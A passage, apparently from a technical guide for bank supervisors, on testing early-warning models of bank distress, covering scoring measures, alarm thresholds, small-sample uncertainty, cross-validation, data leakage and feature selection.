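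Refitting does not always improve the forecasts. When Beutel and colleagues updated a logistic regression every quarter, it flagged 45 of 60 pre-crisis quarters and 35 of 241 calm ones. The version fitted once, on data up to mid-2005, flagged 47 pre-crisis quarters and 22 calm ones. The difference is small given how few crises it is based on, but it gives a supervisor little reason to assume that frequent updates help.

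### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose a supervisor tests its model on 1,000 bank-years (one bank in one year), 20 of which led to distress. The model has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| | Distress followed | No distress followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 (TP) | 98 (FP) | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 (FN) | 882 (TN) | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The letters stand for true and false positives and negatives. The three basic measures are:

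$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 16 out of 114, or 14%. Unlike the other two measures, it depends directly on how common distress is. If *π* is the share of cases that lead to distress, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

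A model's precision, the share of its alarms that are right, depends on how often crises occur in the data. Bussiere and Fratzscher (2002), in *Towards a New Early Warning System of Financial Crises*, reproduced results for several models of currency crises. A model with a two-year horizon had a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 28%, and 30% of its alarms were right. A Credit Suisse First Boston model with a one-month horizon did slightly better on both rates, at 61% and 24%, but only 6.5% of its alarms were right, because a crisis followed in only 2.7% of its cases, compared with 16% for the other model. Precision figures from studies with different horizons or definitions of distress are therefore not comparable.

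A supervisor who acts on the probabilities themselves also needs them to be calibrated. Among all the banks given a probability *p*, a share *p* should enter distress:

$$\Pr(\text{distress} \mid \hat p = p) = p$$

To check this, the team groups similar forecasts and compares the average probability in each group with the share of banks that got into trouble. This takes a lot of data. If 100 banks each have a true 5% chance of distress and their fortunes are independent, anything from one to ten cases would be unsurprising. The Brier score combines calibration and the ability to separate risky banks from safe ones in a single figure, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome *y* (1 for distress, 0 for none):

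$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

A score of zero is perfect, but a forecast can score close to zero just because distress is rare. In the example, a forecast of 2% for every bank would score 0.0196 but would not help the supervisor decide which banks to visit. A model's score is therefore informative only when compared with that benchmark.

None of these measures includes the cost of errors, so researchers also use a policymaker's loss function. Lang and colleagues give each missed case a weight of *μ* and each false alarm a weight of 1 − *μ*:

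$$L = \mu\,\frac{FN}{N} + (1-\mu)\,\frac{FP}{N}$$

A policymaker without a model could flag nobody, which costs *μπ*, or flag everybody, which costs (1 − *μ*)(1 − *π*). Relative usefulness is the share of the cheaper option's cost that the model saves:

$$U_r = 1 - \frac{L}{\min\left[\mu\pi,\ (1-\mu)(1-\pi)\right]}$$

Lang and colleagues set *μ* at 0.9, which treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm. With that weight, the model in the example has a loss of 0.0134, against 0.018 for flagging nobody, and a relative usefulness of 0.26. If a missed case is four times as bad, relative usefulness falls to −0.43 and the supervisor would do better to ignore the alarms. The model breaks even when a missed case is about six times as bad, because it raises 98 false alarms to catch 16 cases.

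Beutel and colleagues use a different version that weights the miss rate and the false-alarm rate instead of the individual errors. With equal weights, the same forecasts have a relative usefulness of 0.70. Sarlin and von Schweinitz's formula for converting between the versions shows that, with 49 calm cases for every distress case, equal weights on the two rates make a missed case 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Two studies can therefore report very different usefulness for equally good forecasts.

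Lang and colleagues' model scored 0.53 on the data used to fit it, 0.35 in the recursive test with fixed features and 0.18 when the features were reselected. Some loss is normal, and even a model that used the true probabilities would make mistakes. In an example from Beutel and colleagues, half of all cases have an 80% chance of a crisis, the other half have a 20% chance, and the alarm threshold is 50%. The true model then misses 20% of crises and flags 20% of calm cases, which gives a relative usefulness of 0.6 when both kinds of error are weighted equally. A nearly perfect test score for a banking-crisis model is therefore a good reason to check the test for mistakes.

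### Setting the alarm threshold

The team has to set the threshold on the training data because the threshold is part of the model. Suppose the lowest predicted probability among the 20 distressed banks in the test was 3.1%. A threshold of 3% would catch all 20, but nobody could have known to choose 3% before seeing which banks got into trouble.

Searching for the best threshold can produce misleading results even within the training data. Sarlin and von Schweinitz simulated random events and features unrelated to them, then chose the threshold that minimised the loss. Although the true reduction in loss was zero, the models seemed to reduce it by 0.03 with 100 observations, 0.01 with 1,000 and 0.0018 with 10,000.

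They propose setting the threshold from the costs alone, as in the earlier rule for inspections, which compared a bank's distress probability with *F*/(*F* + *M*). This threshold equals 1 − *μ*, so a policymaker with *μ* = 0.9 should flag every bank with a distress probability above 10%. The threshold also stays fixed from quarter to quarter. If the team searched for a new one each quarter, a bank could move from safe to flagged even though nothing about it had changed.

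In the simulations, cost-based thresholds performed better on new data on average, but they did better in only slightly more than half of the individual comparisons, and most differences were not statistically significant. Sarlin and von Schweinitz describe the performance as "similar or better" in the journal version, *Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction* (2021). The stronger argument for a fixed threshold is probably that people can understand it and it does not change, though it requires calibrated probabilities.

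### How much 20 cases can show

The hit rate of 80% in the example comes from 16 banks out of 20. With a few different banks in the sample, it could easily have been 70% or 90%. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true hit rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, works fairly well for small samples:

$$\frac{\hat h + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat h(1-\hat h)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

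With *ĥ* = 0.8 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so the model may miss two in five distressed banks or fewer than one in ten. The false-alarm rate is estimated much more precisely, at 8% to 12%, because it is based on 980 calm cases. Adding more calm banks to the test would barely narrow the interval for the hit rate. Narrowing it to about five percentage points either way would take roughly 250 distress cases.

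AUROC has the same weakness because its precision depends mainly on the size of the rarer group. By a common approximation, an AUROC of 0.85 measured on these 1,000 bank-years has a confidence interval from about 0.74 to 0.96.

This makes it very hard to show that one model is better than another. Both models are tested on the same 20 distressed banks, so a fair comparison counts only the banks that one model caught and the other missed. Suppose the first model catches 16 banks and a challenger catches 18, including three that the first missed, but the challenger misses one that the first caught. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as three to one would happen by chance more than half the time. Even a challenger that caught all 20 would not pass the usual 5% test of significance, because a split as uneven as four to nil would happen by chance 12.5% of the time. Holopainen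 and Sarlin wrote in 2015 that researchers had paid little or no attention to testing whether two early-warning methods really performed differently. When a complex model and a simple one score about the same on so few cases, the supervisor has to choose on other grounds, such as how easily staff can understand them.

All these intervals assume independent cases, but real crises come in clusters. The 60 pre-crisis quarters in Beutel and colleagues' test period come from at most nine crises, most of them part of the same global one. If the quarters were independent, a hit rate of 75% would have an interval from 63% to 84%. If a model warned of seven out of nine independent crises, the interval would be about 45% to 94%, and crises with a common cause provide even less information.

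Beutel and colleagues deal with this by bootstrapping. They resample the real data to create many artificial datasets, repeat the analysis on each and measure how much the results vary. They resample blocks of data instead of single rows, to preserve the links between neighbouring quarters and between countries. They also suggest that an authority could use the uncertainty in its daily work by acting when a probability is significantly above the threshold, doing nothing when it is significantly below, and investigating further in between. In their recursive test, this approach gave only 5 false alarms and 6 missed pre-crisis quarters, but more than half of the 301 country-quarters fell into the middle category.

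The simplest way to get more cases is to go further back in time or include more countries. When Beutel and colleagues dropped the 1970s from their data, their logistic regression predicted less well, so the older data seem to have helped. But Bussiere and Fratzscher started their data on currency crises in 1993, because many countries had been closed to foreign investors before then. A supervisor extending its data on bank failures faces the same choice, since banks that failed in 1985 operated under different rules and funded themselves differently than banks do today.

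### Uncertain crisis dates

A test also depends on the record of past crises, which is partly a matter of judgement. The European crisis database that Beutel and colleagues used combines a statistical measure of financial stress with older lists of crises, and its compilers then checked each candidate against qualitative criteria. When Beutel and colleagues switched to Laeven and Valencia's well-known database, their results changed more than in any other check, including those with different features or a shorter sample. In the new test period, 68% of quarters counted as pre-crisis, far more than in the training data.

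Repeating the test with a second database, as they did, shows whether a model's lead depends on one set of dates. A warning window of several quarters also helps, because an error of one quarter in the start date then changes only the labels at the edges of the window. Bussiere and Fratzscher replaced judgement about individual cases with a formula. They calculated an index of pressure on each currency from the exchange rate, interest rates and foreign reserves, and counted a crisis whenever the index was more than two standard deviations above the country's average. Someone still has to choose the cut-off, and if the average covers the whole period, a severe crisis in 2001 can affect whether an episode in 1995 counts.

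The date on which a single bank fails is often the date on which an authority closed it, so it may be less objective than it looks. *Supervising Failing Banks*, a set of slides from February 2026, reports that modern bank failures in the United States usually involve a supervisory decision and almost never surprise supervisors. A model trained on failure dates is therefore partly predicting when the authority will act. If the authority waits until after the model's prediction window has ended, a correct warning can count as a false alarm. The slides also report that failing banks are commonly under public enforcement action, so a team could try dating distress from the first such action and see whether the model's score changes.

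### Quarters during and after a crisis

Once a crisis starts, the data look different from both normal times and the period before. If a team labels these quarters as calm because no new crisis follows, the model learns the wrong contrast. Bussiere and Fratzscher named this post-crisis bias and showed it with averages from 20 emerging economies:

| | Year before a crisis | Normal times | During and after a crisis | Normal and post-crisis times combined |
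|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overvaluation of the currency | 10.7 | 0.4 | −7.5 | −1.6 |
| Short-term debt, % of reserves | 118 | 83 | 110 | 90 |
| Economic growth, % | 3.9 | 6.0 | −0.5 | 4.4 |

Growth before a crisis was two percentage points lower than in normal times. Counting recovery periods as normal times shrinks the gap to half a point, and slow growth almost disappears as a warning sign. But overvaluation then looks like a stronger sign than it is, because currencies fall so far in a crisis.

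The simplest remedy is to drop those periods. Lang and colleagues removed each distress event and the four quarters after it. Bussiere and Fratzscher kept the data and gave the model three possible outcomes: calm, pre-crisis, and crisis or recovery. This uses more of the information, but the model needs a second set of weights, which is hard to estimate from a dataset with 20 distress cases.

Dropping periods also makes the test easier than actual supervision. Beutel and colleagues' recursive test scored 301 country-quarters, fewer than half of the 690 that 15 countries would supply over the test period. The missing quarters presumably include many that fell during a crisis or in the year before one, or that were too recent to have a known outcome. A supervisor cannot leave such quarters out, because nobody knows at the time that a crisis is three quarters away, and people may disagree about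 whether the last one has ended.

### When supervisors act on a warning

If a supervisor inspects a flagged bank and makes it raise capital, the bank may survive because of the warning, and the test will then count that warning as a false alarm. Bussiere and Fratzscher make the same point about countries, where a government may have prevented a crisis by responding to real weaknesses.

A model will look worse as supervisors get better at using its warnings, because a bank they save from distress is counted as a false alarm. Suppose 10 of the 98 false alarms in the example were banks that would have got into distress without the supervisor's help. Counting them as distress cases raises the model's hit rate from 80% to 87% (26 of 30) and the share of its alarms that were right from 14% to 23%.

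The error can also make the model look better than it is. An alarm may prompt an examiner to visit the bank, find hidden losses and lower its rating. In the journal version of *Early warning models in real time*, Gunther and Moore found that unfavourable revisions to banks' accounts were associated with rating downgrades. If a downgrade counts as distress, the alarm has helped cause the event that confirms it. An equally weak bank that the model missed may go unexamined for another year and be counted as not distressed.

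Lang and colleagues counted rescues through state aid and distressed mergers as distress, which corrects part of the problem but misses banks that quietly raised capital after a call from their supervisor. To account for those banks, the authority has to record what it did after each alarm. Reviewers can then check each supposed false alarm and calculate the scores with and without the banks where the authority intervened. They will have to guess what would have happened without the intervention, and they should preferably not be the people who built the model.

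Supervisors can also run a new model for a trial period, logging its predictions for later analysis without showing them to examiners. Bains and colleagues suggest this for challenger models and give the example of Canada's financial intelligence agency, which was developing one for its supervision of money-laundering controls. Predictions that examiners don't see cannot change what happens to a bank, although supervisors will still act on other information. But the longer the trial lasts, the more likely the model is to correctly flag a bank that no examiner then visits.

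An authority that already uses its model could instead inspect a few randomly chosen unflagged banks each year. That would show how often the model misses weak banks, but it would use up some of the examiners' time that the model saves.

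## Cross-validation and leakage

In cross-validation, the team repeats the holdout split several times, holding back a different part of the data each time, so that it tests on all 20 distress cases in the earlier example instead of about four. This works well when the rows of the table are independent. Rows about the same bank, or about many banks in the same year, are not independent, so a model can score highly without having learned much about future distress.

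Such a score is usually due to leakage, which means that the model learns from information it would not have at prediction time, or that the training data share information with the test set. Leakage affects both supervisors' early-warning models and banks' credit models, though a bank with thousands of defaults can more easily design a test free of leakage. Most measurements of leakage come from public datasets unrelated to supervision.

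### K-fold cross-validation

The standard procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the rows at random into *k* groups of about equal size, called folds. Five and ten are common choices.
2. Set one fold aside and fit the model to the others.
3. Score the model on the fold that was set aside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every fold has served once as the test set.
5. Average the *k* scores.

In symbols, if $\hat f_{-j}$ is the model fitted without fold $D_j$, and *S* is a score such as AUROC, then

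$$\text{CV} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} S(\hat f_{-j},\, D_j)$$

If a team assigns 20 distress cases to five folds at random, there is about a 6% chance that at least one fold will have none, and AUROC is undefined for that fold. Stratifying the folds so that each gets four cases prevents this.

After cross-validation, the authority discards the five models and fits a final model to all the data. It uses the five models' average score to estimate how well the final model will perform.

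It is easy to overstate the precision of this estimate because the five scores are not independent: any two of the training sets share three quarters of their rows. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) tested the usual 95% confidence interval, which divides the standard deviation of the fold scores by √*k*, where *k* is the number of folds, on about 1,800 public datasets. The interval contained the model's score on a large separate test set only 55% of the time. Leaving out the division by √*k* raised this to about 87%. If the five AUROCs are 0.78, 0.80, 0.81, 0.86 and 0.90, the usual interval runs from 0.79 to 0.87 and the wider one from 0.73 to 0.93.

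### Nested cross-validation

Most machine-learning models have settings that the team chooses before training, such as how deep the trees may grow. If it tries 20 settings in cross-validation and reports the best score, part of that score is luck. Nested cross-validation separates the choice from the final score by putting one cross-validation inside another:

1. Divide the data into five outer folds and set one aside.
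2. Compare the settings by ordinary cross-validation within the other four.
3. Refit the model with the best setting to all four.
4. Score it once on the outer fold that was set aside.
5. Repeat for the other outer folds and average the scores.

With 20 settings and five inner folds, the team fits 505 models, which takes little time on a table of a few thousand rows. The best settings may differ between outer folds, so the average score describes the whole procedure, including the tuning. The team then runs steps 2 and 3 on the full dataset to get a model for use.

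Roth found that without this separation, choosing the best of ten model configurations by their test scores gave an AUROC 0.040 higher, on average, than choosing one at random. With 50 rows, the gain was 0.115. Part of the gain is real, because some configurations are better than others. Roth estimates that luck accounts for about nine tenths of it in datasets of 2,000 rows, but only a tenth in datasets of 10,000. Supervisory datasets are effectively smaller than their row counts suggest. The one that Beutel and colleagues used for banking crises has about 1,800 country-quarters but only 22 crises.

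A team can raise a model's measured performance by training it with several random seeds and reporting only the best result. When Roth did this with a random forest, AUROC rose by 0.016 with ten seeds and by 0.026 with 100. Logistic regression gained nothing because it produces the same result with every seed. A team can avoid the problem by fixing the seed in advance or averaging results over several seeds.

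Beutel and colleagues used cross-validation only to choose settings, and only on data from before the third quarter of 2005. They then compared the tuned models on data from later years.

### Why random folds fail on supervisory data

With the warning window of 5 to 12 quarters that Beutel and colleagues used, a crisis that began in the first quarter of 2008 marks eight consecutive quarters as pre-crisis, from the start of 2005 to the end of 2006. If a team assigns rows to five folds at random, the chance that all eight land in the same fold is

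$$5 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^{8} = \left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^{7} = \frac{1}{78{,}125}$$

In practice, every crisis ends up in both the training and the test data. When the model scores one of the eight quarters, on average 5.6 of the other seven were in its training set. Credit and house prices move slowly, so those rows look much like the test row, and they have the same label. The model can get the answer right by memorizing that country's boom, which will not help it with the next boom.

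Leakage inflates the measured performance of flexible models most. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, copied a fifth of the test rows, with their labels, into the training data. AUROC rose by 0.026 for random forests but by only 0.007 for logistic regression. The effect on an early-warning model could be smaller, because neighbouring quarters are not exact copies, or larger, because random folds put neighbours of nearly every pre-crisis quarter in the training data. Either way, a supervisor that compares the two methods on random folds gives the random forest an unfair advantage.

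Leakage also occurs when each bank has many rows and those rows are split between the training and test data. A bank's size and mix of business change little from quarter to quarter, so a deep tree can use them to identify the bank and predict its failure from the outcome in its training rows.

Some features also reveal the date. The oil price is the same for every country in a given quarter, so a flexible model can learn that a particular price means 2006, and that 2006 came before a crisis. If Spain's row for that quarter is in the training data, the model can then use the oil price to predict the outcome in Ireland's row.

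### Keeping related rows together

The remedy is to hold out whole groups of related rows. Which rows belong together depends on what the authority wants to know:

| Design | What the team holds out | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random folds | Single rows | Performance on gaps in a record the model mostly knows |
| Folds by crisis | All the quarters around one country's crisis | Performance on a new crisis, perhaps with help from crises elsewhere at the same time |
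| Folds by bank or country | The whole history of some banks or countries | Performance on a newcomer in familiar years |
| Folds by time block | Several years for all banks or countries | Performance in unfamiliar years, with knowledge of later ones |
| Expanding window | The next period, after training on everything earlier | Performance in real time if the authority keeps all its old data |
| Rolling window | The next period, after training on a fixed number of recent years | Performance in real time if the authority drops old data |

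If the team splits the folds by crisis, it also has to assign the calm quarters to folds. It can put each calm quarter in the same fold as the nearest crisis in that country. If a country never had a crisis, the team can put all of its quarters together in any one fold.

*V4FinBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting company bankruptcies, puts all of a company's rows in the same fold and gives each fold the same mix of countries. A model is therefore never tested on a company it was trained on. But every fold covers the same years, so the benchmark does not measure how well a model would perform in a new recession. A supervisor that split its data by bank in the same way would also lack evidence of how its model would perform in a new recession.

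Cross-validation with time blocks tests whether a method carries over to new conditions, but it uses rare cases less evenly. If 12 of 20 bank failures happened in 2009, a model tested on that year has only eight failures to learn from. A poor score could mean that the method does not carry over or that eight failures were too few to learn from.

Holding out blocks of time can also leak information when a block cuts through a warning window. To tune their models, Beutel and colleagues held out 12 consecutive quarters for all countries, trained on everything else, and repeated this for every possible block. An eight-quarter warning window can overlap a 12-quarter block in 19 positions, and in 14 of them part of the window falls in the training data. They used the scores from these blocks only to choose settings, so the leak could have led them to choose settings that were too flexible, but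 it could not inflate their final results.

A gap between the training and test periods keeps quarters that warn of the same crisis from appearing in both. Such quarters are at most seven quarters apart, so discarding seven quarters on each side of the test block is enough. Features calculated from past data may need a longer gap. Four-year credit growth, for example, uses overlapping periods in any two rows less than 16 quarters apart. With an expanding or rolling window, the gap before the test period has to cover the full 12-quarter horizon, as in Beutel and colleagues' recursive test.

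The recursive test described earlier uses an expanding window. A rolling window eventually drops the banking crises of the early 1990s, which helps if banks have changed since then but hurts if those crises supplied most of the model's examples of distress. Many test windows will contain no distress, so the team should pool the forecasts from all windows before scoring them.

*Macroeconomic Predictions using Payments Data and Machine Learning* (2022) identifies another weakness in the usual expanding window. Teams normally tune the model on the last part of the training period, so if that part was calm and the test period contains a crisis, they will have chosen settings suited to calm times. The paper instead draws the tuning points at random from a larger part of the training period, which makes them more likely to include earlier turmoil. Neighbouring dates can then fall on both sides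 of the split between training and tuning data, but the test period remains untouched.

### The methods in the IMF toolkit

In their toolkit for supervisors' own models, Bains and colleagues list five ways to sample data for testing: holdout, k-fold, bootstrap, stratified and rolling time-series. They leave the choice to the data scientists, who should consider the problem, the size of the dataset and how much confidence they need in the result.

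For independent rows, k-fold cross-validation gives a more reliable estimate than a holdout, though it takes more computing. If a model's true hit rate is 60%, a holdout with four distress cases will typically be off by about 24 percentage points, and a cross-validation that tests on all 20 distress cases by about 11. Even a leaky cross-validation can come closer to the true rate, because leakage would have to inflate the estimated hit rate by more than 20 points before the typical error exceeded that of a clean four-case holdout.

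The error in a holdout estimate can go in either direction, but leakage nearly always makes a model look better than it is, and it inflates some models' scores more than others'. Grouped folds avoid this bias and keep most of cross-validation's gain in precision, so a supervisor rarely has a good reason to use random folds.

The bootstrap trains a model on a sample of rows drawn with replacement and tests it on the rows left out, about 37% on average. Bains and colleagues suggest the method for detecting credit-card fraud. On supervisory data, drawing single rows splits the quarters of one crisis between the training and test data, as random folds do, so the team needs to draw blocks of rows instead, as Beutel and colleagues did.

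Combining the bootstrap with k-fold cross-validation can produce unreliable confidence intervals. Roth reran the whole cross-validation on 500 bootstrap samples, and the resulting 95% intervals for decision trees contained the reference score only 22% of the time. Roth attributes this to the instability of trees. Another likely cause is that a bootstrap sample contains several copies of some rows, so copies of the same row can end up in both the training and test data. The intervals for logistic regression, which is less able to memorise rows, contained the reference score 67% of the time.

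Stratified sampling can still put related rows in both the training and test sets. Bains and colleagues describe it as representing each class "equally" in the two sets, which a team should read as the same share of distress cases in each. A test set with equal numbers of distressed and calm banks would make the share of alarms that are correct far higher than in practice.

Their statement that training and test data must share one distribution correctly describes when a test score will carry over to new data, but it is harder to apply. A tool that checks loan records for errors may well meet this condition, since the records look much the same from year to year, but an early-warning model often will not. If a team trains a model on 2010 to 2021, when interest rates in most rich countries were very low, and tests it on 2022 and 2023, after rates had risen sharply, the model may do badly because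 the distributions differ. A random split would hide this failure by mixing the years.

Bains and colleagues recommend rolling validation for time series because it respects the order of events. Banks' quarterly accounts are time series, so this advice covers early-warning models. But a rolling test can cross a change of regime, and then the training and test data do not share a distribution. The authority cannot then both respect the order of events and keep the distributions the same, and rolling validation is the better choice for a model that has to predict the future.

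The difference between random and time-ordered test results varies a lot. Roth compared the two on 14 datasets with real dates, keeping the training sets the same size so that only the order differed. Random testing raised AUROC by 0.023 on average, but the effect was positive in only eight of the 14 datasets. On credit-card fraud, the increase was 0.12 in a sample of 20,000 rows and 0.013 in the full data.

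*Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP* (2026) made the same comparison for models that make predictions from financial news. It used a correlation score on which 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most random splits scored between about 1 and 6.5 times as high as time-ordered ones, with the largest gaps in flexible models with many features. The high ratios are partly due to the low time-ordered scores, the best of which was only 0.06. When scores are this low, the ratio is a poor guide to how many points the leak adds.

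### Leakage from preparing the data

Leakage can also happen before the split, while the team is cleaning and transforming the table. Kapoor and Narayanan drew wide attention to such mistakes in 2023 with a survey that found leakage in 294 papers from 17 scientific fields. By mid-2024, according to Roth, their list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The list contains only papers in which someone found a problem, so it does not show how common leakage is. The remedy is to carry out every preparation step inside the folds, using only the training rows. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a popular dataset on telecoms customers who cancel their contracts, repeats Kapoor and Narayanan's observation that this remedy is well known but rare in published code.

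Some steps matter much more than others. Sharma tested five mistakes on six public and two artificial datasets, comparing each with a clean version on the same random split:

| Mistake | Average change in AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Target encoding on all rows | +0.024 | 0.006 to 0.049 |
| Choosing features on all rows | +0.019 | 0.006 to 0.034 |
| Copies of test rows in training | +0.015 | 0.004 to 0.028 |
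| Scaling on all rows | 0.000 | −0.001 to 0.000 |
| Filling gaps with medians from all rows | −0.001 | −0.003 to 0.000 |

Target encoding replaces a category with the average outcome in that category. If one of five banks in a region failed, all five get the value 20%. When the failed bank is in the test set, this value contains information about the outcome the model is supposed to predict. The leak is worst in small categories. Sharma found an increase of 0.059 with about two rows per category, but only 0.006 with 50 rows.

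Scaling usually means subtracting a feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Calculating these from all rows, including the test rows, is a textbook error, but Roth also found that it had almost no effect. Both studies used random splits, in which the training and test averages are nearly the same. In a time-ordered test, the average can shift, and an average over all years then leaks later information, as a full-sample trend does. Scaling inside the folds avoids this risk and takes no extra effort.

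Oversampling is more dangerous for models of rare events. To stop a model from ignoring the few distress cases, teams often copy them or create artificial ones. The most common technique, SMOTE, picks a distress case *x*ᵢ, finds a similar distress case *x*ₙₙ, and places a new one at a random point between them, as Sehgal and Bhatti (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Approaches for Minority-Class Financial Distress Prediction*, set out:

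$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_{nn} - x_i), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Suppose one failing bank has a capital ratio of 6% and a bad-loan ratio of 8%, and another has a capital ratio of 8% and a bad-loan ratio of 12%. With *λ* = 0.5, SMOTE creates an artificial bank halfway between them, with ratios of 7% and 10%. If the team applies SMOTE before splitting the data, the first bank may end up in the test set while the artificial bank is in the training set, labelled "distress".

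*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* cites demonstrations of this inflation on medical data and on credit-card fraud. Roth found that oversampling raised AUROC by 0.25 in samples of 50 rows and by 0.07 in samples of 2,000. These figures are a rough guide at best, because Roth is inconsistent about whether the oversampling took place before the split or only within the training data.

Recent work on financial data often avoids the error. *ERP-RiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial risk, creates artificial cases only inside the folds of a nested cross-validation. Sehgal and Bhatti, who predict bankruptcies among about 6,800 Taiwanese firms, apply SMOTE only to the training data. They write that they split the data before scaling it, but their summary of the algorithm puts scaling first. The order probably has little effect on their scores, but a validator at a central bank would have to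 look at the code to find out which one they used.

Oversampling distorts the predicted probabilities even when a team does it correctly. If the team copies 20 distress cases until they match 980 calm ones, the model learns from data in which half the cases are distress cases. To undo this, the team can divide the predicted odds by 49. A prediction of 70% then becomes 4.5%, which is just below the 4.8% threshold for an inspection in the earlier example.

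None of these audits examined early-warning models for banks or banking crises, and no comparable audit of supervisors' own models appears to have been published. Leakage is most likely to distort the results of flexible models trained on few events, and much of the work on bank distress uses such models.

### Leaks that no split can reveal

Cross-validation cannot detect a feature that contains information from the future in every row. If a model is built on revised bank accounts, for example, the corrected figures are in both the training and test folds, so the model scores well in each fold but does worse in actual use. This happens even when the folds are split by bank or by year.

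Records of the supervisor's actions can also cause leakage. The number of inspections in a year may predict distress very well, because examiners return to a bank once they are worried about it. If the database holds the total for the whole year, a forecast dated March reflects visits made in November. Even with correct dates, the model may only reproduce what examiners already suspect.

To find such leaks, the team has to check when each feature's values first became available. A feature that raises the score sharply on its own is a good place to start. If the team cannot date a feature's values, it can rerun the test without that feature to see how much of the model's performance depends on it.

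## Justifying the choice of features

A reviewer can use the date a feature's values became available to check that the data arrive in time, but also needs to know why the feature is in the model, which other features the team tried and dropped, and whether the direction of its effect makes economic sense. The list of dropped features is the easiest of these records to lose, and without it nobody can judge how much of the model's success came from searching through many candidates.

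The list of candidate features can easily become long. If a team measures ten balance-sheet ratios as a level, a one-year change and a four-year change, and takes each both alone and relative to similar banks, it has 60 candidates. A supervisor building an early-warning model may have only 20 bank failures for choosing among them, far fewer cases than a bank has for a credit model.

### Selection methods

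In expert choice, staff list the ways banks get into trouble and pick one or two measures of each. Before they look at any outcomes, they also record whether a higher value of each measure should mean more or less risk. This explains why each feature is in the model, and keeping the list short limits the risk of including features that fit the data only by chance, but it does not show that the features predict anything.

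Teams can use a correlation filter in two ways. They can drop features that have little correlation with distress, but they will lose any that matter only in combination, such as uninsured deposits at a thinly capitalised bank. They can also drop one of each pair of features that closely track each other, which makes the model easier to read, though the correlation doesn't show which one to keep. Bains and colleagues allow teams to keep both for a closer look later.

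The lasso selects features while it fits the model. For a logistic regression with *k* candidate features, it solves

$$\min_{\beta_0,\,\beta}\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big]+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k}|\beta_j|$$

The first part measures how badly the probabilities fit the outcomes, and the second adds a penalty for the size of every weight. When *λ* is zero, this is ordinary logistic regression. As *λ* rises, more weights become exactly zero, because a feature stays in only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty it adds. The team has to put all features on the same scale first, or the penalty will depend on whether someone entered a ratio as 0.08 or 8. The lasso can justify a claim that a feature added something to the others in this dataset, but it doesn't show that a dropped feature is irrelevant.

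Recursive elimination starts with all the candidate features. The team fits the model, removes the weakest feature, refits, and continues until the score on validation data starts to fall. This shows how few features the model needs. However, a removed feature cannot return, even if its usefulness becomes clearer in later rounds.

To measure permutation importance, the team shuffles one feature's values among the test rows and scores the model again. If AUROC falls from 0.84 to 0.79, the feature's importance is 0.05. The method works for any model, but it shows only how much the tested model relies on the feature, and a different model might do equally well without it.

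Stability selection repeats another method, often the lasso, on many random halves of the data and keeps the features that it picks in at least a share *c* of them. If each run picks *q* of the *k* candidates on average, the expected number of pure-noise features that survive, *V*, has an upper limit:

$$E[V]\le\frac{q^2}{(2c-1)\,k}$$

With 200 candidate features, ten picks per run and a cut-off of 75%, stability selection lets through at most one noise feature on average. This limit assumes that all the noise features are equally likely to be picked and that the method does better than random guessing. Each half of the data contains only about ten of the 20 distress cases, so features with real but modest predictive value will often miss the cut-off. As in cross-validation, the team should sample whole banks or crises instead of single rows.

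### How noise passes the test

Suppose a team tests 200 unrelated indicators, all noise, on 20 distress cases and 980 calm ones, and keeps those that are significant at the 5% level. On average, ten will pass, and each will look predictive, because with so few distress cases an indicator needs an AUROC of about 0.62 on its own to be significant.

If the team cross-validates a logistic regression built on the ten surviving indicators, it will get an AUROC of roughly 0.8, although the true figure is 0.5. The estimate is too high because the team used the banks in every test fold to choose the features. If the team instead repeats the selection inside each fold, about ten different indicators pass each time and the average AUROC drops to around 0.5. The inflation is far larger than the average in Sharma's experiments, mainly because the list of candidates is long and the distress cases are few.

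A stricter test keeps out noise but also rejects more real features. When a team tests 200 indicators, dividing the 5% significance level by 200 leaves at most a 5% chance that any noise indicator passes. But a real feature whose average differs between distressed and calm banks by half a standard deviation would pass the ordinary test about 60% of the time and the stricter one only about 7% of the time. A shorter list of candidates is often the better protection, since a team that tests eight features needs a less severe correction.

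If the team takes its features from published studies of the 2008 crisis, other researchers have already used data from that crisis to select them. Repeating the selection inside the cross-validation folds will not correct for this earlier selection.

### When features resemble one another

Credit growth can mean growth over one year or five, in bank loans or all lending, adjusted for inflation or divided by GDP. In *Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises?*, Drehmann and Yetman (2021) found that different measures of excess credit often had correlations of around 0.9. When two features in a linear regression have a correlation *ρ*, each weight's variance grows by the factor

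$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

When two features have a correlation of 0.9, the variance inflation factor is 5.3, so the standard errors of their coefficients are about 2.3 times as large as they would be if the features were uncorrelated. Changing a few of the banks in the sample can then shift most of the weight from one feature to the other.

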